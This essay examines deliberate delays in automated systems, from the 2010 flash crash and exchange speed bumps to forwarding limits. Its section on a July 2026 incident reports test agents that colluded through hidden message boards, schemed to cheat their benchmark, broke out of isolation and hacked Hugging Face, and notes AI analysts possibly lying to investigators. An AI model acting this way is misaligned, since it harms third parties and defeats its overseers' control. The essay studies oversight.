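# Deliberate delay in automated systems: designing pauses that give human overseers time to understand

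## What a designed pause is and what it can do

A designed pause is a delay deliberately built into an automated system so that something can happen before the system continues. It may last microseconds or months. Stock exchanges, payment networks, social media platforms and factories all use such delays, and people have proposed them for AI agents and for the training of AI models. People usually want a pause because the system acts faster than they can follow. It can take thousands of actions while a person reads one line of a log, and the problem may lie in the combined effect of those actions, which a person can't see from any single line.

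In the well-documented flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors were already worried that day about European government debt. The key contract was the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

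At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the report's executive summary. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had sold on this scale before, it had traded partly by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

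High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long, probably bought the first batch. They built up a net position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce it. In those minutes they also traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly buying and reselling them, and all of these trades counted as volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Short of other buyers, the high-frequency programs then began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Waiting buy orders dropped below 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent.

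At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, automatically stopped matching orders for five seconds. Five days later, the executive chairman of the exchange's parent company explained the mechanism to a congressional subcommittee (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). It deals with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If stop orders are about to trade beyond a preset distance (six index points for the E-Mini), the exchange's computers suspend matching. Traders can still change or cancel orders and enter new ones, except for orders to trade at whatever price is available. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen more than 40 points, to 1097.

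Selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second halt, and CFTC and SEC staff thought the halt helped cause the turn. Slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff prepared for a joint meeting also put the start of the rebound at the halt. Duffy credited the halt too, but he had an exchange to defend, and in his second-by-second account several firms were already buying at the low of 1056, apparently just before matching stopped. He pointed out that the stock market had no such function and that individual shares kept falling for minutes, which supports him a little. But this is one event without a control, so it can't settle how much of the recovery was due to the halt.

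The fund's program kept selling after trading resumed, until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of them as buyers came back and prices rose.

Individual shares fared worse, and pauses were part of the reason. At about 2:45 many of the programs that normally keep bids and offers on display shut themselves off because prices had moved past preset limits. Firms had built in these pauses so that traders and risk managers could judge conditions before going on. In interviews with the staff, people said they used the time to check whether the prices might be a data error, where their losses and risk limits stood, whether exchanges might later cancel trades and leave them holding one side, and whether their systems could cope. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

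A significant number then withdrew from the market. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. So few real quotes remained that some orders met only placeholder quotes, and shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

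Finding the cause of the crash took far longer. That day, the SEC and CFTC (2010) issued a three-sentence statement that promised a review but gave no cause. CME's investigators, who had the exchange's own records, spent four days examining a period with more than 3 million system messages. Duffy then told Congress that they had identified no trading that contributed to the break in the stock market, which is hard to reconcile with what the regulators' staffs later concluded. Preliminary findings came out twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). In August, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said staff were still going through raw order data and interviewing market participants, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC, CFTC to Issue September Report on 'Flash Crash'* (2010). The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. A joint advisory committee's recommendations followed in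 February 2011, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Three jobs for a pause

The events of that afternoon show a pause doing, or failing to do, three quite different jobs.

A pause can break a feedback loop, a process whose output drives it harder. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, which added to the volume, and falling prices triggered stop orders, which pushed prices lower. The pause has to interrupt some link in the loop for long enough, but nobody needs to know that the loop exists. CME's function was meant for runs of stop orders in general and had no information about the mutual fund. It probably did little to slow the fund's program directly, since five idle seconds only slightly reduce a one-minute volume count. More likely, it interrupted the run of stop orders and let bids accumulate while trading was stopped.

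A pause can also let slower parties catch up with faster ones. CFTC and SEC staff suggested that prices were moving so fast that longer-term buyers, and traders who profit from price gaps between markets, were unable or unwilling to supply enough bids. The five-second pause may have helped some of them. Pauses can be much shorter than that, because the slower party is often another computer. The stock exchange IEX, for example, delays every incoming message by 350 millionths of a second.

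Another job of a pause is to give people time to understand what is happening. The understanding time runs from the first sign of a pattern until a person can explain it well enough to choose a response. The five-second halt was long enough for people to notice that trading had stopped, but not to find out that one seller's program was selling faster in response to volume that other programs were generating by trading with each other. There is no sign that anyone at the exchange, the fund or the regulators had grasped this by 2:45:33, and the official explanation took almost five months. So on the available evidence the halt did the first job rather well, but it did not help people understand what was happening.

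An overseer who must choose a response needs to understand less than an investigator who must assign causes, so it would be unfair to expect a pause to provide the understanding found in a published report. The traders whose programs had shut down needed about 15 minutes to satisfy themselves that their data and systems were sound, and many then returned to the market. They had answered the narrow question of whether it was safe for them to trade, but still didn't know what had caused the crash. Because the time needed depends on the question, a designer can't say how long a pause should be without first specifying what reviewers must answer.

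Much of the evidence on pauses concerns breaking runaway loops and evening out speeds, and much of it comes from financial markets. This matters when people use market halts as a model for overseeing other automated systems. If a brief halt steadies prices, that is a reason to expect brief halts to interrupt other runaway loops, but it is weak evidence that a halt of any given length will let a reviewer understand what a few hundred AI agents have been doing.

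### The basic terms

An *emergent pattern* is a regularity that arises from many actions together and that nobody can see in any one of them. For example, a motorway jam can form without an accident when each driver brakes a little for the car in front. The crash was also an emergent pattern. Duffy told Congress that CME's investigators had found nothing anomalous in the activity levels or strategies of the firms that traded most heavily in that hour. A reviewer checking each action separately, however carefully, would probably have approved nearly all of them.

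Designed pauses come in several forms, which differ mainly in what starts and ends them. A *standing delay* applies to every action of a given kind, even when nothing looks wrong. Some shop safes, for example, open ten minutes after the manager enters the code, whether or not there is a robbery. A standing delay needs no detector, so no suspicious action of that kind can avoid it, but every honest user has to wait every time.

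A *hold* is a standing delay between the decision to take an action and the action taking effect, during which someone can cancel it. Some email programs use a hold to offer an "undo" button for a few seconds after the user presses "send". Without the chance to cancel, the delay would only postpone the action.

A *triggered halt* begins when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Examples include CME's five-second stop and market circuit breakers, which are named after the household device that cuts the current when too much flows. Such a halt interferes little with normal operation until it starts. Its usefulness depends on whether the designer chose the right quantity and threshold, and on whether an emergent pattern shows up in that quantity at all.

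An *approval gate* is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person's consent. For example, a supermarket self-checkout stops at a bottle of wine until an attendant confirms the customer's age. The pause lasts until the person answers, which may be far too long if the attendant is busy, or only a second if she waves everyone through. Different forms of pause can also be combined. A trading program that shuts itself off at a price limit and then waits for a risk manager uses a triggered halt followed by an approval gate.

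### Where the idea comes from

The general case for slack in fast systems owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow sorted technologies by two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little room to wait or improvise. Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, however good the staff, because small failures combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. In his terms, a designed pause loosens the coupling by adding time between steps.

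Perrow's scheme explains why slack is worth having, but it gives no method for deciding how much. Placing a technology on his two scales is largely a matter of judgement, and researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some complex, tightly coupled operations run for years with very few accidents. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity, and the crash supports this warning. Each firm's private pause was sensible, and CFTC and SEC staff accepted that one firm's withdrawal might hardly matter, but when many firms paused at once, their combined withdrawal made bids for some shares vanish.

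In computing, Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) collects cases in which engineers slowed their own systems on purpose. The stock exchange IEX delays every message by 350 microseconds by sending it through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. Bitcoin makes participants solve hard and otherwise useless mathematical problems. An iPhone locks out anyone who mistypes the passcode, for longer after each further mistake. These designs are inefficient only when the problem is defined narrowly: IEX's coil is wasteful if the only aim is to match buyers with sellers, but it makes sense if the designer also wants the market to be fair. Ohm and Frankle argue that designers use such devices when the efficient version would fail to protect some human value, most often fairness or trust, and that regulators should learn from the practice and sometimes impose it.

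That makes deliberate delay respectable, which is useful in a field that trains its students to optimise, but it isn't enough to justify a pause for oversight. The coil changes which trading strategies are profitable and the lockout slows down guessing, and both would work just as well if nobody was watching. A value such as fairness doesn't settle the matter by itself either, since Ohm and Frankle record that high-frequency traders say IEX is the one acting unfairly.

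*Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) comes closer to the idea of a pause that helps people understand. It argues that the drive to remove friction from digital services does hidden harm to people's ability to think and to deal with each other, and that the law should put some friction back. Its examples include a delay before a social media post appears, a notice that prompts deliberation, and a question that tests whether a user understands what a click will do. It treats friction as a means rather than as something good in itself.

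Most of Frischmann and Benesch's argument concerns US law. Many attempts to regulate speech have failed under the First Amendment, but US courts have long accepted rules on its time, place and manner, such as a ban on megaphones in the middle of the night or a permit requirement for a march. Frischmann and Benesch contend that much friction-in-design regulation belongs in the same class and would face only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny, so long as it is neutral about content. If a US legislature required a delay on all posts, the rule could meet that condition, and a required halt triggered by how fast posts spread might too, but one triggered by posts making a particular claim presumably could not. They also concede that two of the examples they explore are politically infeasible and would probably fail in court even under intermediate scrutiny.

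This kind of friction has a further limitation for oversight, because it prompts only the person who is acting to reconsider a single act. Someone who waits a minute before sharing a post may well notice that it is cruel or false, but she can't see that forty thousand accounts are sharing it in the same hour. Only someone who can see many actions at once would notice that, so the pause has to reach that person.

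### What a designer has to settle

Designers first have to settle how much time people need, because the other choices depend on it. In the crash, interrupting the loop took seconds, checking that they could trade safely took firms about a quarter of an hour, and a full account took months. Designers then have to choose the kind of delay. If people need only seconds, delaying every action might work. If reviewers need hours, delaying everything is rarely bearable, and designers have to consider holding only a few consequential actions, or halting the system only when something seems wrong.

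A halt of that sort needs a trigger. The stock market's own emergency halts did not take effect on 6 May, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 per cent and the threshold at that hour was 20 per cent. The design also needs to specify who reviews the situation once the halt begins, what data they see, and what power they have to cancel or restart. The firms that paused had thought about when to stop, but many of their staff then faced ten times the usual volume with no way to follow it, and stopping altogether was the safest course.

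A pause can also harm people who had no say in it. Many of the trades at absurd prices began as orders from retail customers, who were selling into a market that others had just left.

Finally, the effect of a pause depends on what rivals do. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but no other exchange slowed down with it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch had made things worse. Duffy told Congress this was because orders went to less liquid electronic venues instead. He wanted halts to match across markets, and warned that restrictions on high-frequency trading in the United States might simply move it to Europe.

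## How long people need to see and understand a pattern

When an automated system starts to do harm, several things have to happen before anyone stops it. Enough data has to arrive for the pattern to show. Someone then has to notice the pattern, work out what is going on, and decide what to do, and the action has to take effect. Understanding is only part of this total response time. A designer deciding how long a pause should last can estimate each stage separately, because the stages are slow for different reasons.

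### Estimating each stage

How long the data takes to arrive is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer needs about 30 cases of two accounts acting in step before she will rule out coincidence, and such cases turn up twice a minute. She can't know anything for 15 minutes, however good she is. If the logs reach her in hourly batches, she may wait 75. (How to set an automatic alarm on such data is a statistical problem of its own.)

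A team can use its paging records to measure how long people take to notice an alarm, as long as it looks at nights and weekends separately. Deciding takes as long as reaching someone with the authority to stop the system, which the team can time by calling them. For the last stage, the team has to press the stop button in a test and time how long the system keeps running.

The time people need to understand what is happening is the hard part to estimate. The best method is probably to replay the logs of an old incident to people who don't know what caused it, and time how long they take to reach the right explanation. Timing only their first explanation would underestimate how long they need, since people often settle early on a wrong one. The slow results matter more than the average, because people may be just as slow in a real incident.

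### What human-factors research has measured

Drivers who take over from an automated car are the most studied case. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers intervened, on average, a little under three seconds after the car asked them to or the hazard appeared. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at motorway speed with no emergency, the drivers took anywhere from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

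Drivers can take hold of the wheel much faster than they can understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to mark the other cars' positions on a plan and estimate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to 7 to 12 seconds, but improved little with more time. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed shows a driver whether a gap is closing, so a driver who has her hands on the wheel after three seconds may still lack the information she needs most. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled.

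These drivers were looking at a familiar scene, the road, and everything they needed to see was in front of them. A person reviewing software logs has neither advantage, so the driving figures are best treated as a lower limit on the time a reviewer needs.

Watching a system that works well also makes people slower. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, at five levels of automation from none to full, and then made the expert system fail. People who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They could still report what was in front of them about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant. This was a laboratory task with a short period of automation, so the exact timings don't carry over to a control room. Still, the result suggests that a drill with a fresh team that expects a problem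 will underestimate the time needed by someone who has watched the system run without problems for six months.

Nuclear regulators deal with this uncertainty by not relying on operators to act quickly. Under the principles Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses to judge plant designs, a plant should need no human action for about the first 30 minutes after a fault that requires fast protection. Operators may well act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on it. A US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, allows separate time for diagnosis and for working the controls, much like the stages above.

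People can need more than half an hour to understand a pattern. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators took two hours and 22 minutes to block the leak. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the idea of closing the backup valve came from a supervisor who had just arrived.

Too many alarms can overwhelm people who could cope well with any one of them. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a guide widely used in the process industries, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994.

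Operators respond more slowly when alarms are frequent, partly because the alarms queue. If an operator can handle μ alarms an hour and λ arrive at random, the average time from alarm to finished response is 1/(μ − λ) hours, under the usual simple assumptions. Suppose an operator needs five minutes per alarm, so μ is 12. Her average response takes ten minutes with six alarms an hour, 30 minutes with ten, and an hour with eleven, even though she works at the same speed throughout. A response time measured on a quiet day is therefore a poor predictor of response times on a busy day, and an emergent pattern is likely to make the day busy.

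### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

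The first signs came weeks earlier, around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using an internal software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused the store to fail. The next day responders found that intruders had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, repaired it and rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board.

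Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The data had arrived by 27 June and people had noticed it, but they failed at the stage of building a picture of what was happening. There seems to have been a pause, since cyber tests had to "resume" on 7 July. Responders fixed the broken server, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone used the pause to ask why agents that were supposed to be isolated were writing to each other.

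On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in over a weekend, and that AI-assisted monitoring had caught it by connecting separate signals. A longer report on 27 July appears more critical of the company, judging by the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several layers of security had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts weren't given enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the connection was made late.

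At this point Hugging Face knew about an attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI didn't know that agents running on its own machines were attacking another company. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, another alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym again, and this time they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine.

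On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that this was how OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) made this public the next day. Attribution had taken nine days from the first leak of Hugging Face's production secrets. Because it required the two companies to share information, more staff at either one might not have made it much faster.

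Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

The fullest explanations came on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI published 37 pages, and METR and Redwood published 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

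#### What no single transcript could show

A careful reader of one agent's log could have seen that something was wrong, because agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found other agents, and many discussed how to cheat the test. But the same reader couldn't have seen how large and organised the effort was. METR describes one agent that sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent.

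Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task so that others could learn how the scoring worked. In a single log, this could look like an agent breaking its own setup. A reader could recognize it as an experiment only by seeing who received the results. Files were even harder to understand from a single entry, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. METR began with 1.2 million entries and reduced them to about 70,000 messages and files.

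Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed and led nowhere. By noze's figures, 7,677 of them occurred on 11 July alone, more than five a minute. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 49 hours to read all 17,600 once, not counting time to think about how they were connected.

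#### Using AI to read faster

Hugging Face gave its log to AI agents and reports that they did in hours what would usually take days. METR also used AI, on a larger scale. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing. METR thinks the job would have been impossible in that time without AI.

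METR's AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, which people then had to spend time checking. One analyst missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied, since the model doing the analysis was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. AI can shorten the reading, but people have to spend some of the time saved on checking its work, and a reviewer in the middle of an incident may not have time to do that.

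Even the final account was incomplete. METR couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

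Nobody could keep a system waiting that long for every alert, and OpenAI's new procedure doesn't require it. OpenAI now aims for the software that reads its agents' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the warning is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they no longer have to understand the problem before they stop it. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company is assessing its own remedy. The alert of 27 June also reached people, who let the run continue, so the rule about pausing when in doubt is probably more important than the monitoring.

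### Slowing the process or speeding up the people

Under that procedure an hour could pass between the software finding a problem and anyone stopping it. How much that matters depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every d minutes, then over a response time of T minutes it multiplies by

2^(T/d).

If people take 60 minutes to respond (T = 60) and the harm doubles every 10 minutes (d = 10), it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. Running the process at a third of the speed raises d to 30, so the harm doubles only twice and grows 4-fold. Responding in 20 minutes at the original speed would have the same effect, because the growth depends only on the ratio of T to d.

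One of the two options is usually easier than the other. Suppose the 60 minutes consist of 10 for enough data to arrive, 5 to notice the pattern, 30 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 for the action to take effect. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| Change | T (minutes) | d (minutes) | Growth in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 64-fold |
| Staff notice at once | 55 | 10 | about 45-fold |
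| Staff build the picture twice as fast | 45 | 10 | about 23-fold |
| Process runs at a third of the speed | 60 | 30 | 4-fold |
| The same, but data also arrives at a third of the speed | 80 | 30 | about 6-fold |
| Staff stop the process first and investigate afterwards | 20 | 10 | 4-fold |

Even halving the time people need to understand a pattern leaves a 23-fold increase here. Slowing the process works far better, even after accounting for the slower arrival of evidence. Stopping the process first works equally well, because nothing grows during the long stages of understanding and deciding, and it doesn't slow normal operation. However, it also means stopping for false alarms.

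Real harm seldom doubles for long. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, which is between five and six doublings. The number then took several more days to reach about 1,200, which is fewer than five further doublings, and part of that growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched. The formula best fits the early phase of a spreading problem, which is also when a fast response helps most. If harm builds up at a steady rate, halving the response time only halves the damage.

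The formula fails when the harm comes from one irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database. People cannot undo the harm afterwards, so a delay helps only if it comes before the act.

### When no human window is long enough

Some systems finish before a person can perceive what they are doing, and there is a serious argument against putting a human in the decision path of such systems. A delay too short for understanding still slows the system. It also leaves a record that a person approved the action, and that person then takes the blame for a decision she had no real chance to make.

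*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Some of these systems have to react within milliseconds, and a policy cannot give them more time because the projectile's flight determines how long they have.

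For decisions about people and vehicles, ARI bases the five seconds largely on driving research, which it reads as showing that people grasp almost nothing in under three seconds and understand more until about seven. This is weak support for the number, because a driver can learn a good deal about a road by looking at it for five seconds, but the officer in ARI's opening example can't learn how the computer reached its 94 per cent confidence score by looking at the score. She has time to read it, but she can't find out whether the radio signal behind it really came from the ship in the picture. ARI also cites a Patriot missile crew in the Iraq war that had less than ten seconds and shot down a British Tornado jet, though it concedes that five seconds might not have prevented this.

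ARI's upper limit has a different problem. It comes from research in which people found it harder to tell friend from foe when position data arrived about ten seconds late. They were working from old information, which is different from having ten seconds to think about fresh information. A longer window might help more than ARI suggests, provided the display stays up to date.

If people can't act in time, they have to make their decisions earlier or later. They can decide in advance when a defence system may be switched on, what it may shoot at and what makes it stop by itself. They can also decide after an automatic stop whether the system should start again, as the trading firms did in the flash crash. Similarly, in British nuclear plants, machines handle the first half hour and people take over when they have had time to think.

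Designers should hesitate to accept that a system belongs in this class, though. Defenders can't delay an incoming rocket, but OpenAI chose how many agents to run at once and how long to leave them running. It could have run the same tests in smaller batches and had the results a few days later.

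## Speed bumps, batches, rate limits and holds that always apply

Smaller batches would have slowed OpenAI's agents even if nobody had suspected a problem. Every delay that always applies has this advantage, because it also slows emergent patterns that nobody has thought to look for. But a delay helps only if new information arrives during the wait and reaches a person or machine that can still act on it.

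### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a very short delay on every order sent to an exchange. IEX uses its 350-microsecond delay to protect investors from traders who see that a price is out of date before the exchange has updated it. Many orders on IEX are pegged to the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer on all US exchanges. Suppose these are $10.00 and $10.02, so a pegged buyer will pay $10.01. If they then fall to $9.98 and $10.00, the midpoint moves to $9.99. Without the delay, a trader with a faster data line could sell to the pegged buyer at $10.01 before IEX updates the order, and gain two cents a share.

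Markets Media's *IEX Thwarts Predatory Trading* describes the route an order took in the exchange's original layout. With the speed bump in place, the trader's attempt goes like this:

1. The sell order enters IEX's system at a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey.
2. It travels through the 38-mile coil. Light needs about five microseconds per kilometre of glass, so the coil takes up roughly 300 of the 350 microseconds. Most of the rest is the trip to a second data centre in Weehawken, which takes 37 microseconds according to IEX's *Product Update*.
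3. Meanwhile, IEX receives the new prices from other exchanges, which don't pass through the coil, and lowers the pegged order to $9.99.
4. The sell order reaches the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, and finds a buyer at $9.99 instead of $10.01.

IEX moved its main data centre in 2024 and lengthened the coil to 44 miles to keep the delay the same, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*.

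Cancellations pass through the same coil as the fast trader's order, so the delay doesn't help an investor cancel an ordinary fixed-price offer in time. The speed bump mainly protects orders that IEX itself reprices. In 2020 IEX added an order type that extends this protection to displayed offers by moving them when a formula predicts that the price is about to change.

IEX's speed bump is too short to give a person time to understand anything. IEX co-founder Don Bollerman writes in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of* that the delay is a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. People needed seven seconds or more to take in a clip of traffic, which is at least 20,000 times as long as the delay. US regulation has also kept speed bumps short. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, its staff indicated that delays of less than a millisecond were acceptable.

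Some evidence suggests that the speed bump protects one machine from another. In a doctoral dissertation, Zhu (2022) found that trading conditions improved more for volatile shares after IEX introduced it. This makes sense, because volatile prices go out of date more often. But Zhu also found that a very similar delay at the exchange NYSE American had a very different effect because of a few design differences.

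A speed bump can also fail if some participants don't have to wait. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*, the New York Stock Exchange opposed IEX's application partly because IEX's own broker, which forwards orders to other exchanges, was exempt from the delay. Traders who dislike the delay can also use exchanges without one, where most US share trading takes place.

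### Batch auctions

Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead can take everything on offer. To make this race for speed pointless, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then trade them all at a single price.

Suppose these orders arrive during one interval:

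| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $10.05 or less | 250 shares at $9.98 or more |
| 200 shares at $10.03 or less | 250 shares at $10.01 or more |
| 400 shares at $10.00 or less | 300 shares at $10.04 or more |

At $10.00, buyers want 900 shares but sellers offer 250. At $10.04, buyers want 300 and sellers offer 800. At any price from $10.01 to $10.03, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500. The exchange therefore trades 500 shares at a single price, regardless of who sent an order first. That price is $10.02 if the exchange's rule is to take the middle of the range.

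Suppose news that the share is worth $10.10 arrives 40 milliseconds into the interval. Sellers have another 60 milliseconds to withdraw or raise their offers. If one of them fails to react, several fast traders will bid against each other for her shares. The price rises towards $10.10, and she receives most of the gain. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest trader would have bought her shares at the old price.

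Speed still matters when news arrives just before an auction closes. If fast traders are δ ahead of slow ones and the auctions are τ apart, the fast traders have an advantage for only a fraction

δ/τ

of the news. With a lead of 100 microseconds and auctions every 100 milliseconds, that is one piece of news in a thousand.

The race to trade first, which batch auctions address, is well documented. Budish and his colleagues studied price gaps between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the profit from each gap hardly changed, so faster trading had sped up the race without ending it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. It found about one race a minute in each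 large share, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. It estimated that ending them would cut one part of the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

There is less evidence about the remedy. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years, most recently every five seconds, which shows that a large market can run this way. It switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

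Batches are useful for oversight because the exchange can examine many orders together before any of them trades. Software could measure the imbalance between buyers and sellers in a tenth of a second, but people need longer. US exchanges publish this imbalance for several minutes before their closing auctions, which gives traders time to send offsetting orders.

Hundreds of programs can still sell in the same batch, and they all get the same low price. If that price prompts more programs to sell in the next auction, the market can crash over several batches.

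### Rate limits

A rate limit slows things that spread through many small actions. WhatsApp once let users forward a message to 256 chats at a time. In 2018, after false rumours had led to killings in India, it cut the limit to five there and 20 elsewhere. It made the limit five everywhere in January 2019.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, modelled the effect of these limits. They joined 6,470 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, recorded which users the groups had in common, and tracked about 784,000 different images around national elections. They then simulated a message that starts with one person. Everyone who sees it has some chance of passing it on, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

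Lower limits slowed the message down but did not stop it if people were keen to share it. The paper's results section gives a tenfold reduction in speed, but its conclusions give up to a hundredfold, so the lower figure is safer. Even with a limit of five, the message could spread quickly once the model used realistic gaps between posts. Under one assumption about timing, 60 per cent of users in the Indian groups had seen it within 200 minutes. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks for over 80 per cent of users to pass it on.

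Forwarding limits do less than one might expect. Suppose each group has 255 other members, one in a hundred of them forwards the message, and nobody receives it twice. Each person who forwards the message then adds, on average, 2.55 new sharers for every group they send it to.

| Groups per person | New sharers per sharer | Rounds to reach a million sharers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | about 3.5 |
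| 5 | about 13 | about 5.4 |
| 1 | about 2.6 | about 15 |

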